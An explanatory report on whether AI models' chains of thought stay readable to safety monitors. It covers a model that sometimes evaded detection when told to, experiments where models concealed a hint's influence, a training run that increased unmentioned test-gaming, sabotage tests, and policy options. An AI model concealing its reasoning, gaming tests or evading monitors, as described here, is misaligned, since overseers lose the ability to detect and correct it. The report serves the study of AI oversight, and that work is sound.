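OpenAI also measured controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The skill is harmless in itself, but a model that can shape its chain of thought at will might also be able to hide something in it. In OpenAI's earlier study of 13 leading models, none succeeded more than 15.4% of the time. In the new tests, when chains of thought were about 1,000 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the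 model before that.

Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so the danger seems to be greatest for tasks that need little reasoning. Monitors with access to both the model's actions and its chain of thought did much better than those with access only to its chain of thought.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it seemed to behave better. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra showed signs of test awareness more often, in 9.6% of cases compared with 2.8% for Sol, but the improvement was just as large when OpenAI left those cases out.

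These figures are encouraging, but they depend on a monitor, and Astra is harder to monitor. Flags could have dropped partly because the monitor missed some misbehaviour. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline in monitorability beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It is looking at alternatives such as monitoring the model's internal numbers. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical reading of the system card, doubts that any of these will be ready in time.

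### Was the architecture to blame?

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture didn't cause the jump in controllability, which grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but other evidence also suggests that much of the decline has causes other than architecture.

Raschka argues that better models need fewer words. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar results, and few people conclude that Sol is hiding something. A model that makes fewer mistakes has less to correct in writing. This would explain the shorter reasoning, but the loss of evidence would still be a problem for a monitor.

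OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki helped supervise, appeared on 10 November. It examined two warning signs, controllability and how much a model can do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. Some architecture changes improved models' ability without written reasoning, but so did lower perplexity, which means better prediction of text.

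Perplexity is a bigger problem than architecture for rules meant to preserve monitorability, because lowering it is the basic aim of the first stage of training. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also finds a strong link between perplexity and what models can do without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, though it calls both of its warning signs imperfect. A ban on looped transformers could remove one contributor to this trend but wouldn't stop it.

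Training can also directly make a model less open about gaming tests. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an experiment from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. During a small training run in which the model's thoughts affected its reward, the share of test-gaming cases where the model didn't mention the gaming rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the thoughts didn't affect the reward, the share stayed about the same.

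Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) ran the most direct test of looping in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. They used two small versions of Ouro, which let them change only the number of loops. They gave the model a question with the right answer presented as the user's guess. A monitor then checked whether the chain of thought stated that the model had relied on the guess.

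The table shows the monitorability scores of the smaller model when the researchers told it to conceal the guess's influence:

| Subject | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on five other tasks hardly changed. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that looped models as a group were harder to monitor.

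The results fit the idea that extra depth is the problem, whether it comes from loops or from more layers. But these models have at most 2.6 billion parameters, probably far fewer than Astra. They also normally run four loops, so running them with eight may have effects that a model designed for eight wouldn't show. The comparison with ordinary models is even weaker evidence, because those models were also trained differently.

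### How much a model can do without writing

Researchers estimate this ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the longest tasks that a model can usually complete without written reasoning. OpenAI's system card cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that Astra's horizon may be about ten times that of earlier models. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer customers a version that skips written reasoning, but the result indicates how much Astra could do without leaving any reasoning for a monitor to read.

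This seems to conflict with Pachocki's reassurance about depth, but both can be true, because even a small increase in depth could lengthen the horizon considerably. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate, from experiments on open models, that the horizon doubles each time the number of layers grows by 30%. On that estimate, doubling the number of layers would make the horizon about six times as long.

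The calculation is rough because the researchers who estimated the 1.3 figure weren't very confident in it, loops probably add less than new layers would, and Astra's training also improved. Another, more reassuring rough estimate in the same analysis suggests that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to escape detection in one set of sabotage tests.

In May 2026 the AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, a report on how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. In December, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in the models the institute had tested before release. The institute doesn't sell AI models, so its findings are valuable support for what OpenAI reported about its own.

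### Reading hidden reasoning by other means

Overseers could still examine a model's internal numbers if it stopped reasoning in written text. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested this in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, using small models, some that reasoned in text and some that used continuous latent reasoning. They asked each question with and without a hint containing the right answer. A good monitor, seeing only the version with the hint, should notice when the hint changed a model's answer.

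The most reliable monitor was a probe, a small program trained to recognise the hint's influence from the model's internal numbers as it answered. It worked fairly well whichever way the model reasoned. Ferreira and colleagues also translated the hidden thoughts into words. A monitor trained on these translations did about as well as the probe on maths problems but worse on general questions. The type of task and access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was in text.

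These are good reasons not to treat all hidden reasoning as unreadable. But the researchers knew what they were looking for and could train the probe on labelled examples. A person reading a chain of thought may notice a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for. A probe also needs access to the model itself, whereas anyone with the transcript can read the chain of thought.

Some researchers think looped models could be slightly easier to understand than ordinary ones of the same depth. A model that runs 32 layers twice does the same number of steps as a 64-layer model, but it has half as many layers to study, and the second pass can only repeat the operations of the first. This is a guess, and it compares models of equal depth, whereas the critics fear that looping will make much greater depth practical.

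### What Astra gained, and what readability would cost

Astra is much more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult maths problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles and generalisation on which Sol scored 7.8%. Astra also uses fewer tokens than Sol to reach the same accuracy. Raschka thinks most of the improvement came from better data and training, and only a little from looping. OpenAI hasn't published figures that would settle this.

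Estimates of how much looping saves differ widely. Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. Raschka's account makes such large savings look doubtful, because running 22 layers twice takes about as much calculation as running 44 layers once. The clearest saving is in memory, since the model stores only half as many layers. Raschka describes a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary models with roughly equal computing power per token, total size and memory for past tokens. It estimated that the looped models needed 6.8 to 18% less computing power to train to the same standard.

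Kahn notes that hidden reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to copy a model by training their own on its output. A company might therefore want hidden reasoning even if the savings were small.

The monitorability tax is the extra cost or lost performance that a developer accepts to keep a model monitorable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes one case, in which a developer uses a smaller model and lets it think for longer. The smaller model can match a larger one that thinks briefly, and its longer chain of thought gives the monitor more to read, but the total computing cost is higher. Suppose the large model solves a problem with 2,000 tokens at $10 per million, and the small one needs 15,000 tokens at $2 per million. The large model costs 2 cents and the small one 3 cents, so the tax is 1 cent, or 50%.

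There may be less demanding options. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which reported that study, found that asking a model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the model's reasoning about them improved detection. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) added a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's answer. This made all three of their deliberately degraded test models easier to monitor. Using a monitor's verdict as the reward could teach the model to fool the monitor, but their method doesn't do this.

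If looping saves 6.8 to 18% of the computing power for training, as the September study suggests, a developer who gave it up would need roughly 7 to 22% more. A second hull added a similar proportion, 9 to 17%, to the cost of building a tanker. Kahn's figures would imply that an ordinary model needs two to ten times as much computing power.

Giving up continuous latent reasoning might be less of a sacrifice for now. In tests by Ferreira and colleagues, a model that wrote out its steps got 61.9% of primary-school maths problems right, while the two that used hidden thoughts got about 56%. Hidden reasoning took fewer steps, so it needed less compute. If researchers close the accuracy gap in larger models, giving up hidden reasoning will be a bigger sacrifice.

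## Other AI designs proposed as safer substitutes

Restricting looped models would only keep AI about as readable as it is now. Ordinary transformers can still deceive people or pursue goals that nobody gave them, so some researchers have proposed safer replacements: predictors without goals, systems with mathematical guarantees, models whose inner workings people can understand, and AI confined to narrow tasks. Some narrow systems are already in wide use, but nobody has built a safer substitute that does everything a leading general-purpose model does.

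### Predictors without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop a design called Scientist AI. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes a system that forms theories about the world and uses them to answer questions with probabilities. LawZero argues that an agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to act. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to calculate answers.

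This design is meant to remove "implicit agency", or goals that a model picks up without its designers intending it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) attributes the hazard to the way companies train today's models. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Later training rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them, which can teach a model to flatter or manipulate.

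The core of Scientist AI is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor might assign 5% to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

The Predictor's training data would separate facts from claims. Measurements, proofs and program outputs would count as facts, and nearly everything else would go in as a record that a particular person said something at a particular time. Suppose ten sellers of a vitamin claim on their websites that it cures colds. An ordinary language model learns that text about the vitamin tends to continue with praise, whereas the Predictor learns that ten sellers praised it and has to estimate separately how likely they are to be right. That estimate can stay low because the sellers' profits explain their claims well.

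The training also has to be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Suppose a model predicts that a bank will fail, and worried savers withdraw their money until the bank does fail. If developers rewarded the model for being right, it could learn to make predictions that cause bank failures. Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor only on a fixed set of past data. Developers couldn't choose between two versions by comparing how they performed in use, though they could add the outcomes to the data for a later model.

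A separate program, the guardrail, decides whether to release each answer. The Predictor estimates the probability of a listed harm if the answer goes out and if it doesn't, and the guardrail compares the log-odds of the two, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. An answer that raises the risk from 1% to 3% raises the log-odds by about 1.1, while one that raises it from 30% to 32% raises them by only 0.09. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block the first answer and release the second, although both add two percentage points. The measure works well for rare disasters but could be too lenient where the risk is already high.

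The same method could supervise other companies' agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor could estimate the consequences of installing it.

### What the safety proof shows

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a listed harm above a set limit. Their main result is a bound on the chance that training produces one:

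chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group when randomly initialised networks are grouped by their score on the training objective. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network is at most one in a million.

The proof is a few lines long, and most of the argument is about why C and R should be small. C should be small because nothing in the training rewards causing harm. R should be small because a serious harm usually takes many errors in the same direction. In the paper's example, a Predictor supervises a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 important messages to each of them. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000.

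Bengio and colleagues offer that figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. Errors often share a cause. A Predictor that failed to recognise one style of manipulation could misjudge all 10,000 messages, so R could be far larger than the example suggests. Bengio and colleagues say that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. Tests could show that R is too large for a particular design, but tests alone couldn't prove that it is small enough.

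The proof also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, errors caused by too little data, or agents built on top of the Predictor. Someone also has to specify which outcomes count as harmful, which is hard.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Critics say a predictor without goals is easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask it how likely each of a thousand actions is to achieve some goal, then carry out the one most likely to succeed. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online critique, argues that the design would have the same kinds of alignment failures as agents.

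Bengio accepts that the conversion is possible and now plans to use it. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he said that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is an agent with similar guarantees. He acknowledged the main danger, that a clever agent could search for plans the guardrail wrongly approves. If the guardrail misses one harmful plan in 1,000, an agent that proposes a single harmful plan will almost certainly be blocked, but one that proposes 10,000 will get about ten approved.

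Bengio proposes training the agent and the guardrail together as one network. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and training would keep the agent away from plans that the guardrail can't judge well. This is a sensible answer to the search problem, but for now it is weaker than the objection. It depends on the network knowing where it is likely to be wrong. Bengio said the mathematics for the Predictor can be extended to agents, but the paper he published two months later leaves their safety to future work. He also conceded that someone could remove the guardrail.

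A Predictor that only supervised other agents would avoid much of this difficulty. But like any form of controlled use, it would protect people only where companies kept it running.

### Cost, progress and what a rule would cover

LawZero hasn't published a trained Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million more, according to LawZero (2026). That should pay for a serious test, but Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models, more than LawZero can afford. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that critics think Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

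Bengio doesn't expect training to cost much more than for ordinary models, because it would use the same methods. Running a Predictor of equal ability alongside an existing model would roughly double the computing cost, though he thinks a specialised guardrail could be smaller. These estimates are optimistic. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that the long-term plan is to train Scientist AI from scratch, so companies couldn't adapt the models they have. Someone would also have to sort enormous amounts of text into facts and claims, and Bengio and colleagues specify what that process must achieve but don't provide a finished method.

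Scientist AI is defined by its training data and objective rather than its architecture. Bengio said it could use transformers or whatever else works best. It could even run on a looped transformer. The design includes an Explainer, which writes out the statements behind a prediction so that the Predictor can check each one. But Bengio and colleagues admit that the network might hold beliefs that never appear in those statements. A rule requiring Scientist AI would therefore not guarantee readable reasoning, and an inspector would need the training data and code to check compliance.

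### Systems with formal guarantees

An AI system that behaved well in testing may still behave unexpectedly in situations nobody tested. To remove this hazard, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Bengio, proposes proving that a system will behave well in every case that a mathematical description covers.

The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system will stay within the specification. If full proof is impossible, the verifier can instead give an upper limit on the probability of failure.

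Suppose an AI system controls the water level behind a dam:

- **World model:** rain and rivers raise the level by at most 10 centimetres a day, and the system can lower it by up to 15.
- **Specification:** the level must never exceed 500 centimetres.
- **Safety rule:** whenever the level is above 490, the system must release at least 10 centimetres that day.

A level that starts at 500 or below will stay there, because one day's inflow can raise a level of 490 or less to 500 at most, and between 490 and 500 the release at least matches the inflow, so the level can't rise. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because a simple program can check each decision and override any that breaks the rule.

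The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency budgeted £59 million for this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple set up. The programme has funded mathematical tools and possible applications, such as running electricity networks. Its central idea is a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only with a proof that the action is safe enough.

In 2009 Australian researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. AI models are now good at writing proofs that a computer can check, so such work should take much less labor. But nobody has produced a comparable guarantee for a general-purpose AI system acting in the outside world.

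The main difficulty is that a proof guarantees safety only if its world model is accurate. If a landslide pushes 30 centimetres of water towards the dam in an hour, which the model doesn't allow for, the valley floods even though the proof is valid. A dam is also easier to model than the people an AI assistant talks to. No one has equations that predict whether a piece of advice will ruin someone's life, or a precise definition of harm that covers it.

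Supporters reply that a world model can be built on cautious assumptions, such as far more water than anyone has ever recorded, and that the system can switch to a safe fallback when its surroundings stop matching the model. They also point out that many valuable uses, such as power grids and factories, are fairly well understood. This is convincing for those uses, but it means the approach would replace specialised control systems more than general-purpose assistants.

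A guarantee of this kind applies to the whole system, including the checks around the AI model, so the model could have any architecture. A rule requiring such a guarantee would therefore be a performance standard. An inspector could use a computer to check the proof in minutes, but judging the world model would take experts in the relevant field.

### Models built to be understood

A model's internal numbers may hide a dangerous plan or a bad reason for a decision. Researchers usually try to interpret models after training, but a few have changed the architecture to try to make models easier to interpret from the start.

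In an ordinary transformer, nearly every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, so the cause of any behaviour is spread across many connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, describes models in which training forces most connections to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

The researchers could then trace how a model did simple tasks. In one task, the model completed a line of computer code by closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it. One unit detected a quotation mark, another registered whether it was single or double, and an attention step copied that information to the end. The model could still do the task when the researchers switched off everything except these few parts, but failed without them. On average, a task needed about one-sixteenth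 as many parts as in an ordinary model of similar ability.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of equal ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero connections while keeping the models interpretable. They suggest using small sparse models to study mechanisms that larger ones may share, and have linked sparse models to ordinary ones for this purpose. This research could be valuable, but it would make sparse models a tool for inspecting today's models rather than a replacement for them.

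Concept-based language models are closer to practical use. They pass information through a layer in which many of the units stand for concepts that people have named, such as "legal advice" or "sarcasm". A user can see which concepts contributed to a word in the output and strengthen or weaken some of them. The largest well-known example is Steerling-8B, which the start-up Guide Labs released in February 2026. It has 8 billion parameters, about 33,000 named concepts and another 100,000 or so that it learned on its own. Guide Labs said the model had about 90% of the ability of comparable models.

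A named concept can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest. A model might use small variations in its "sarcasm" concept to pass along unrelated information, and Steerling has a further channel for whatever the concepts leave out. Guide Labs answers that over 84% of the contribution to each word comes from the concepts. That helps explain ordinary answers, but it is less reassuring about a rare, dangerous plan, which could fit in the remainder.

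### Pushing more reasoning into text

Another option is to make a model do less of its reasoning in its layers and more in its readable chain of thought. The simplest way is to train a small model to write a lot, which OpenAI described as accepting a "monitorability tax". *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, by Karthik, Liza and colleagues, predicts that this will be too expensive for leading models, because training a model to reason at length brings smaller gains per dollar than the first stage of training.

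They propose letting a model stop early instead. An easy word may be settled halfway through the layers, and an ordinary model can use the remaining ones for hidden work on what comes later. Karthik and colleagues added exit points to a small model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, and trained it to stop once its prediction was close to the final one. They tried several settings on 50 school maths problems and had another AI model rate how coherent the answers were:

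| Setting | Words that exited early | Layers saved on average | Coherence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 8.9 |
| Cautious | 37% | 4.6% | 8.5 |
| Medium | 47% | 6.4% | 7.5 |
| Aggressive | 59% | 22.4% | 1.1 |

The exits work, but the experiment doesn't yet show that they make a model easier to monitor. The main part of the plan, a second stage of training that rewards even earlier exits, was still in development. Karthik and colleagues warn that a model might respond by writing filler that looks like reasoning while deciding in the early layers. They plan to test for this by changing words in the chain of thought and seeing whether the answer changes.

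They also hope that skipping layers will save money, which would give companies a reason to adopt the design. At the medium setting, the saving would disappear if the model wrote about 7% more text, and the design is meant to make it write more. The model can still use all 28 layers for a difficult word, so its opaque serial depth stays the same and a rule limiting that depth wouldn't reward the design.

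### Narrow and bounded systems

The researcher Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could be a large collection of services, each of which does one limited task and then stops. He wanted to avoid the hazard of a single agent with broad abilities and long-term goals of its own. To plan a bridge, one service might draw designs, another test them under load and a third estimate the cost, and an engineer would choose a design. Separate services could also speed up AI development by writing code, running experiments and checking results.

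Narrow systems are the only one of these families with a long record of success. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2020, predicts the shapes of proteins. With only about 93 million parameters, it largely solved a problem that biologists had worked on for fifty years, and its database covers more than 200 million proteins. It can't write an email or break into a computer, but a narrow system can still be dangerous if its one task is dangerous, such as designing toxins.

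The writer Gwern Branwen had already made the main case against this idea in 2016. Customers want the whole job done, and a system that can act, gather information and correct its own mistakes will usually outperform one that waits for a person at every step. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to combine the services, and the result may behave like the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. Drexler answers that people can still have separate systems propose, criticise and approve a plan, and limit each system's time and resources. That is technically possible, but the leading companies now sell general-purpose agents, so the market evidence so far supports Branwen's view.

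In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argues against combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He would allow systems such as AlphaFold, which is highly capable in one field but has little autonomy, and self-driving cars, which are autonomous but can only drive. He would even allow powerful general-purpose assistants under close human direction. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) summarises his plan as limits on computing power, backed by greater legal liability for systems that combine all three properties.

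A developer can add autonomy after a model is finished. A short program turns a chatbot into a simple agent by repeatedly feeding its output back to it and giving it access to a web browser. Greater liability could deter companies from doing this, because it would apply to the finished product regardless of who assembled it. It would do little to deter criminals or anyone who couldn't pay the damages.

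Barnett and colleagues judged that regulators could already limit computing power and inspect data centres without new technology, but that monitoring through the chips themselves had no working prototypes. Inspectors who counted chips would learn how much computing power a company had used, but not whether it had built a general-purpose agent or a very large weather model. Drexler's and Aguirre's proposals both limit what developers train a system to do and how people use it, so a rule would have to define "narrow" and "autonomous" without relying on the architecture.

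### How ready the substitutes are

Designs that change the architecture would be the easiest for an inspector to recognise, but they are either far more expensive than ordinary models or too new for anyone to know how much safer they are.

| Design | What a rule would define | Demonstrated safety property | Largest working example | Performance gap | Could an inspector tell it from other models? |
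|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Training data and objective, plus a guardrail | None yet, only a conditional proof | None published | Unknown | Only with the training data and code |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Proofs about the whole system | Proven limits in simple, well-described settings | No general-purpose system | Can't yet handle open-ended tasks | Yes, but experts must judge the world model |
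| Weight-sparse transformer | Architecture | Researchers can trace some simple behaviours | Tens of millions of non-zero connections | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power | Yes, by counting connections |
| Concept-based model | Architecture and training | Users can trace most of the output to concepts | 8 billion parameters | About 10%, according to its maker | Yes, but not whether the concepts mean what their names suggest |
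| Early-exit model | Architecture and training | None yet for monitorability | 1.5 billion parameters | Coherence of 7.5 instead of 8.9 at the medium setting | Yes, but not whether the written reasoning is genuine |
| Narrow or bounded system | Limits on training and use | Can't do most tasks outside its field | Many in commercial and scientific use | None on its own task, very large on others | Partly, by testing it for other abilities |

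## Applying phase-out tools to AI

The six phase-outs removed technologies already in wide use. A rule against hidden AI reasoning would mostly keep a new technology from spreading, because the safer design is the ordinary transformer. Developers already know how to build it, so the substitute is fairly cheap for now. But regulators would have to act on a forecast and restrict designs that companies keep secret, in an industry that replaces its models quickly.

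### Banning a design

A design standard would prohibit companies from training latent-reasoning models, so it would need to define them. The online essay *categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos*, about the Astra dispute, compares two definitions. A categorical rule would ban any loop that doesn't pass through readable text. A threshold rule would limit how many hidden steps a model can take in a row, whether those steps come from looping or from more layers.

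These definitions can give opposite results. A categorical rule would ban Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, and allow an ordinary model with 64 layers. A threshold of 50 layers would do the reverse.

According to the essay, most technical experts prefer a threshold, since a 128-layer model that loops eight times isn't inherently harder to monitor than an ordinary one with 1,024 layers. But nobody has agreed on a number, and companies don't publish how many layers their leading models have, so no company can clearly break the limit. The essay moderately favours the categorical rule because it is easier to enforce. It compares this rule to the nuclear taboo, which covers even nuclear weapons that are weaker than the largest conventional bombs, because there is no obvious place to set a limit on explosive power.

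A categorical ban would probably also rule out designs like DiffusionGemma, which researchers found about as monitorable as an ordinary model. Either definition could also push developers towards a different hazard. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that AI agents may start sending each other internal numbers instead of text. Some ways of doing this would add little to opaque serial depth, so a company could stay within a depth limit while its agents made joint plans that nobody could read.

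### Testing the finished model

A performance standard would require that people can still catch a model misbehaving, whatever its architecture. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed one in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. Companies would agree to use a model internally only if it can't carry out difficult sabotage without a monitor noticing, even after researchers have tried hard to bring out that ability. In such tests, researchers give the model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and use a second model to check for suspicious behavior.

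Hubinger thinks hidden reasoning is bad almost entirely because it helps a model hide sabotage. Some researchers expect that tools for reading a model's internal numbers will make up for the loss of readable reasoning. If they are right, the monitor can use those tools and the model will pass. Otherwise, the model will fail, and the company will have to improve its monitor or undo whatever made the model harder to watch. People who disagree about latent reasoning could therefore accept the same rule. Hubinger would start with a joint statement from the companies rather than a full ban.

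The test would also cover ordinary transformers, which a ban on loops would miss even though they are getting better at reasoning without text. One commenter liked the proposal because it would require monitoring to keep up with their progress.

Whoever writes the rule would still have to choose a passing score. Suppose a model completes 60 of 200 sabotage tasks and the monitor catches 57 of those 60. They would have to decide whether three missed tasks are too many.

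### Can a company refuse its own model?

The most detailed reply to Hubinger argues that this dispute is hard to win once a company has trained the model. By then the company has spent a great deal of money, and its staff want to release the model. Changing the architecture means training again, so the company would be tempted to patch the model with a little extra training and declare the monitor good enough. The same dispute would recur with every new model.

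The company could also dispute much about how the test is run. Hubinger concedes that the trickiest question is how hard testers should push the model to evade the monitor. Training the model directly against the monitor is probably too strict a test in the long run, while pushing it only gently could let a dangerous model pass.

Astra is some evidence for the critic, because OpenAI reported that the model was harder to monitor and released it anyway. But drug regulators often refuse products that companies have spent years developing, and they can do that because they don't own the drug. Under Hubinger's opening version, each company would judge its own model, so the critic's objection is much stronger there than against a regulator's test.

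### Do the tests measure enough?

The critic's other main objection is that tests cover only the kinds of misbehaviour researchers already know to look for. A model could become less readable in other ways without scoring lower.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries more broadly that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or taught them to do well on the tests.

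Another commenter asked why anyone should trust this kind of evidence when companies had recently failed to catch serious misbehaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running. A test result is therefore of little use unless the rule also requires the company to keep the tested monitor running.

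### Would the evidence arrive in time?

Hubinger's side of the exchange answered calls for an immediate ban with the good point that clear evidence that a design harms monitoring makes it easier to get the design removed from the next training run. The critic agreed, but doubted that the evidence would come soon enough. A new architecture might not visibly change the first model that uses it, yet still make hidden reasoning improve faster with each generation.

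Suppose the longest task that a model can do without written reasoning would take a person 10 minutes. With the ordinary design this grows by half in each generation, and with the new design it doubles:

| Generation | Ordinary design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 3 | 23 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 4 | 34 minutes | 80 minutes |

If tests can reliably detect only a twofold difference, nobody will be sure about the new design until the fourth generation. By then the company may have built its software and training methods around that design. The critic therefore wants to have the fight now, before companies invest heavily and while politicians are paying attention.

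Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve CFCs on the basis of a plausible theory, then moved to a full phase-out when the evidence improved. An early rule on AI architecture could make a similar compromise by starting with a modest limit, as long as someone had the power to tighten it.

### Using both

The critic suggested combining a commitment on architecture with one on monitorability. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who work on safety at Google DeepMind, make a similar case in an essay for the DeepMind Institute. As Davies and Bearman summarise it, developers would preserve transparent architectures, through their own commitments or possibly regulation, and a developer that moved away from written reasoning would have to show that its model was no harder to monitor.

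This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the new design. With asbestos, American law put that burden on the regulator, and the ban took decades. The combination resembles the international tanker rules, which required a double hull or an approved alternative.

Combining the two rules looks better than using either alone. A regulator can calculate a design's depth before training, so most refusals would come before developers had paid for the expensive training run. A design that turned out to be readable could still win approval despite its depth. However, nobody can test a model before it is trained. Developers would need permission to train smaller versions first, and a small model may not behave like a large one.

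### Making companies report

Disclosure is the tool with the most detailed proposals, partly because it doesn't require anyone to agree on a limit. Redwood Research wants AI companies to do three things:

- **Report opaque serial depth**, with outside verification, for every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes internal prototypes, because a company can drop a design more cheaply early in its research.
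- **Share evidence about monitorability**, and let outside experts check the unedited results and run their own experiments, perhaps every six months.
- **Publish a policy** on which designs they consider risky, what evidence would clear one, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

Redwood also suggests stating a model's depth as a multiple of a freely available model's depth, with both measured by the same published method. That would fix the main problem with Jakub Pachocki's claim that Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4. *What is neuralese?* notes that outsiders have no direct evidence of how many steps Astra takes.

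Davies and Bearman chose five indicators from a list of 21, after scoring each for things like how informative it is and how easily an outsider could verify it:

| What a company would provide | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Access for approved outsiders to raw chains of thought and details of the architecture | Whether the model still has to write out complex reasoning |
| A legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) | Whether people can read that reasoning |
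| Results from several kinds of faithfulness test | Whether the text matches how the model reached its answer |
| The share of harmful actions that the monitor misses | Whether monitoring works |
| The monitor's results with and without the chain of thought | Whether reading the chain of thought still helps |

For example, a monitor might catch 60% of harmful actions by watching only what the model does, and 85% if it can also read the chain of thought. If that 25-point gap shrank to 5, either the chain of thought would have become less useful to the monitor or monitoring of actions would have improved.

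Davies and Bearman admit that the scores behind the list are mostly the judgement of two people, but their audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind is useful. They rated all three companies' reporting as full for the last indicator and only partial for the other four. The companies also use different tests, so nobody can compare their models properly.

The companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Competitors could train their own models on published reasoning. Anthropic also says sharing information about architectures "presents a high risk of inadvertent leaks", though it would generally try to share what evaluators need. Redwood thinks evaluators could verify depth without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. That is much weaker than measuring a ship's hull, but it might catch a company that lied outright.

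Publishing chains of thought could also backfire. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, issued a brief also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The forum chose not to recommend public disclosure because disclosure might pressure developers to train their models to write reasoning that looks good. Giving access to only a few evaluators would avoid most of that pressure.

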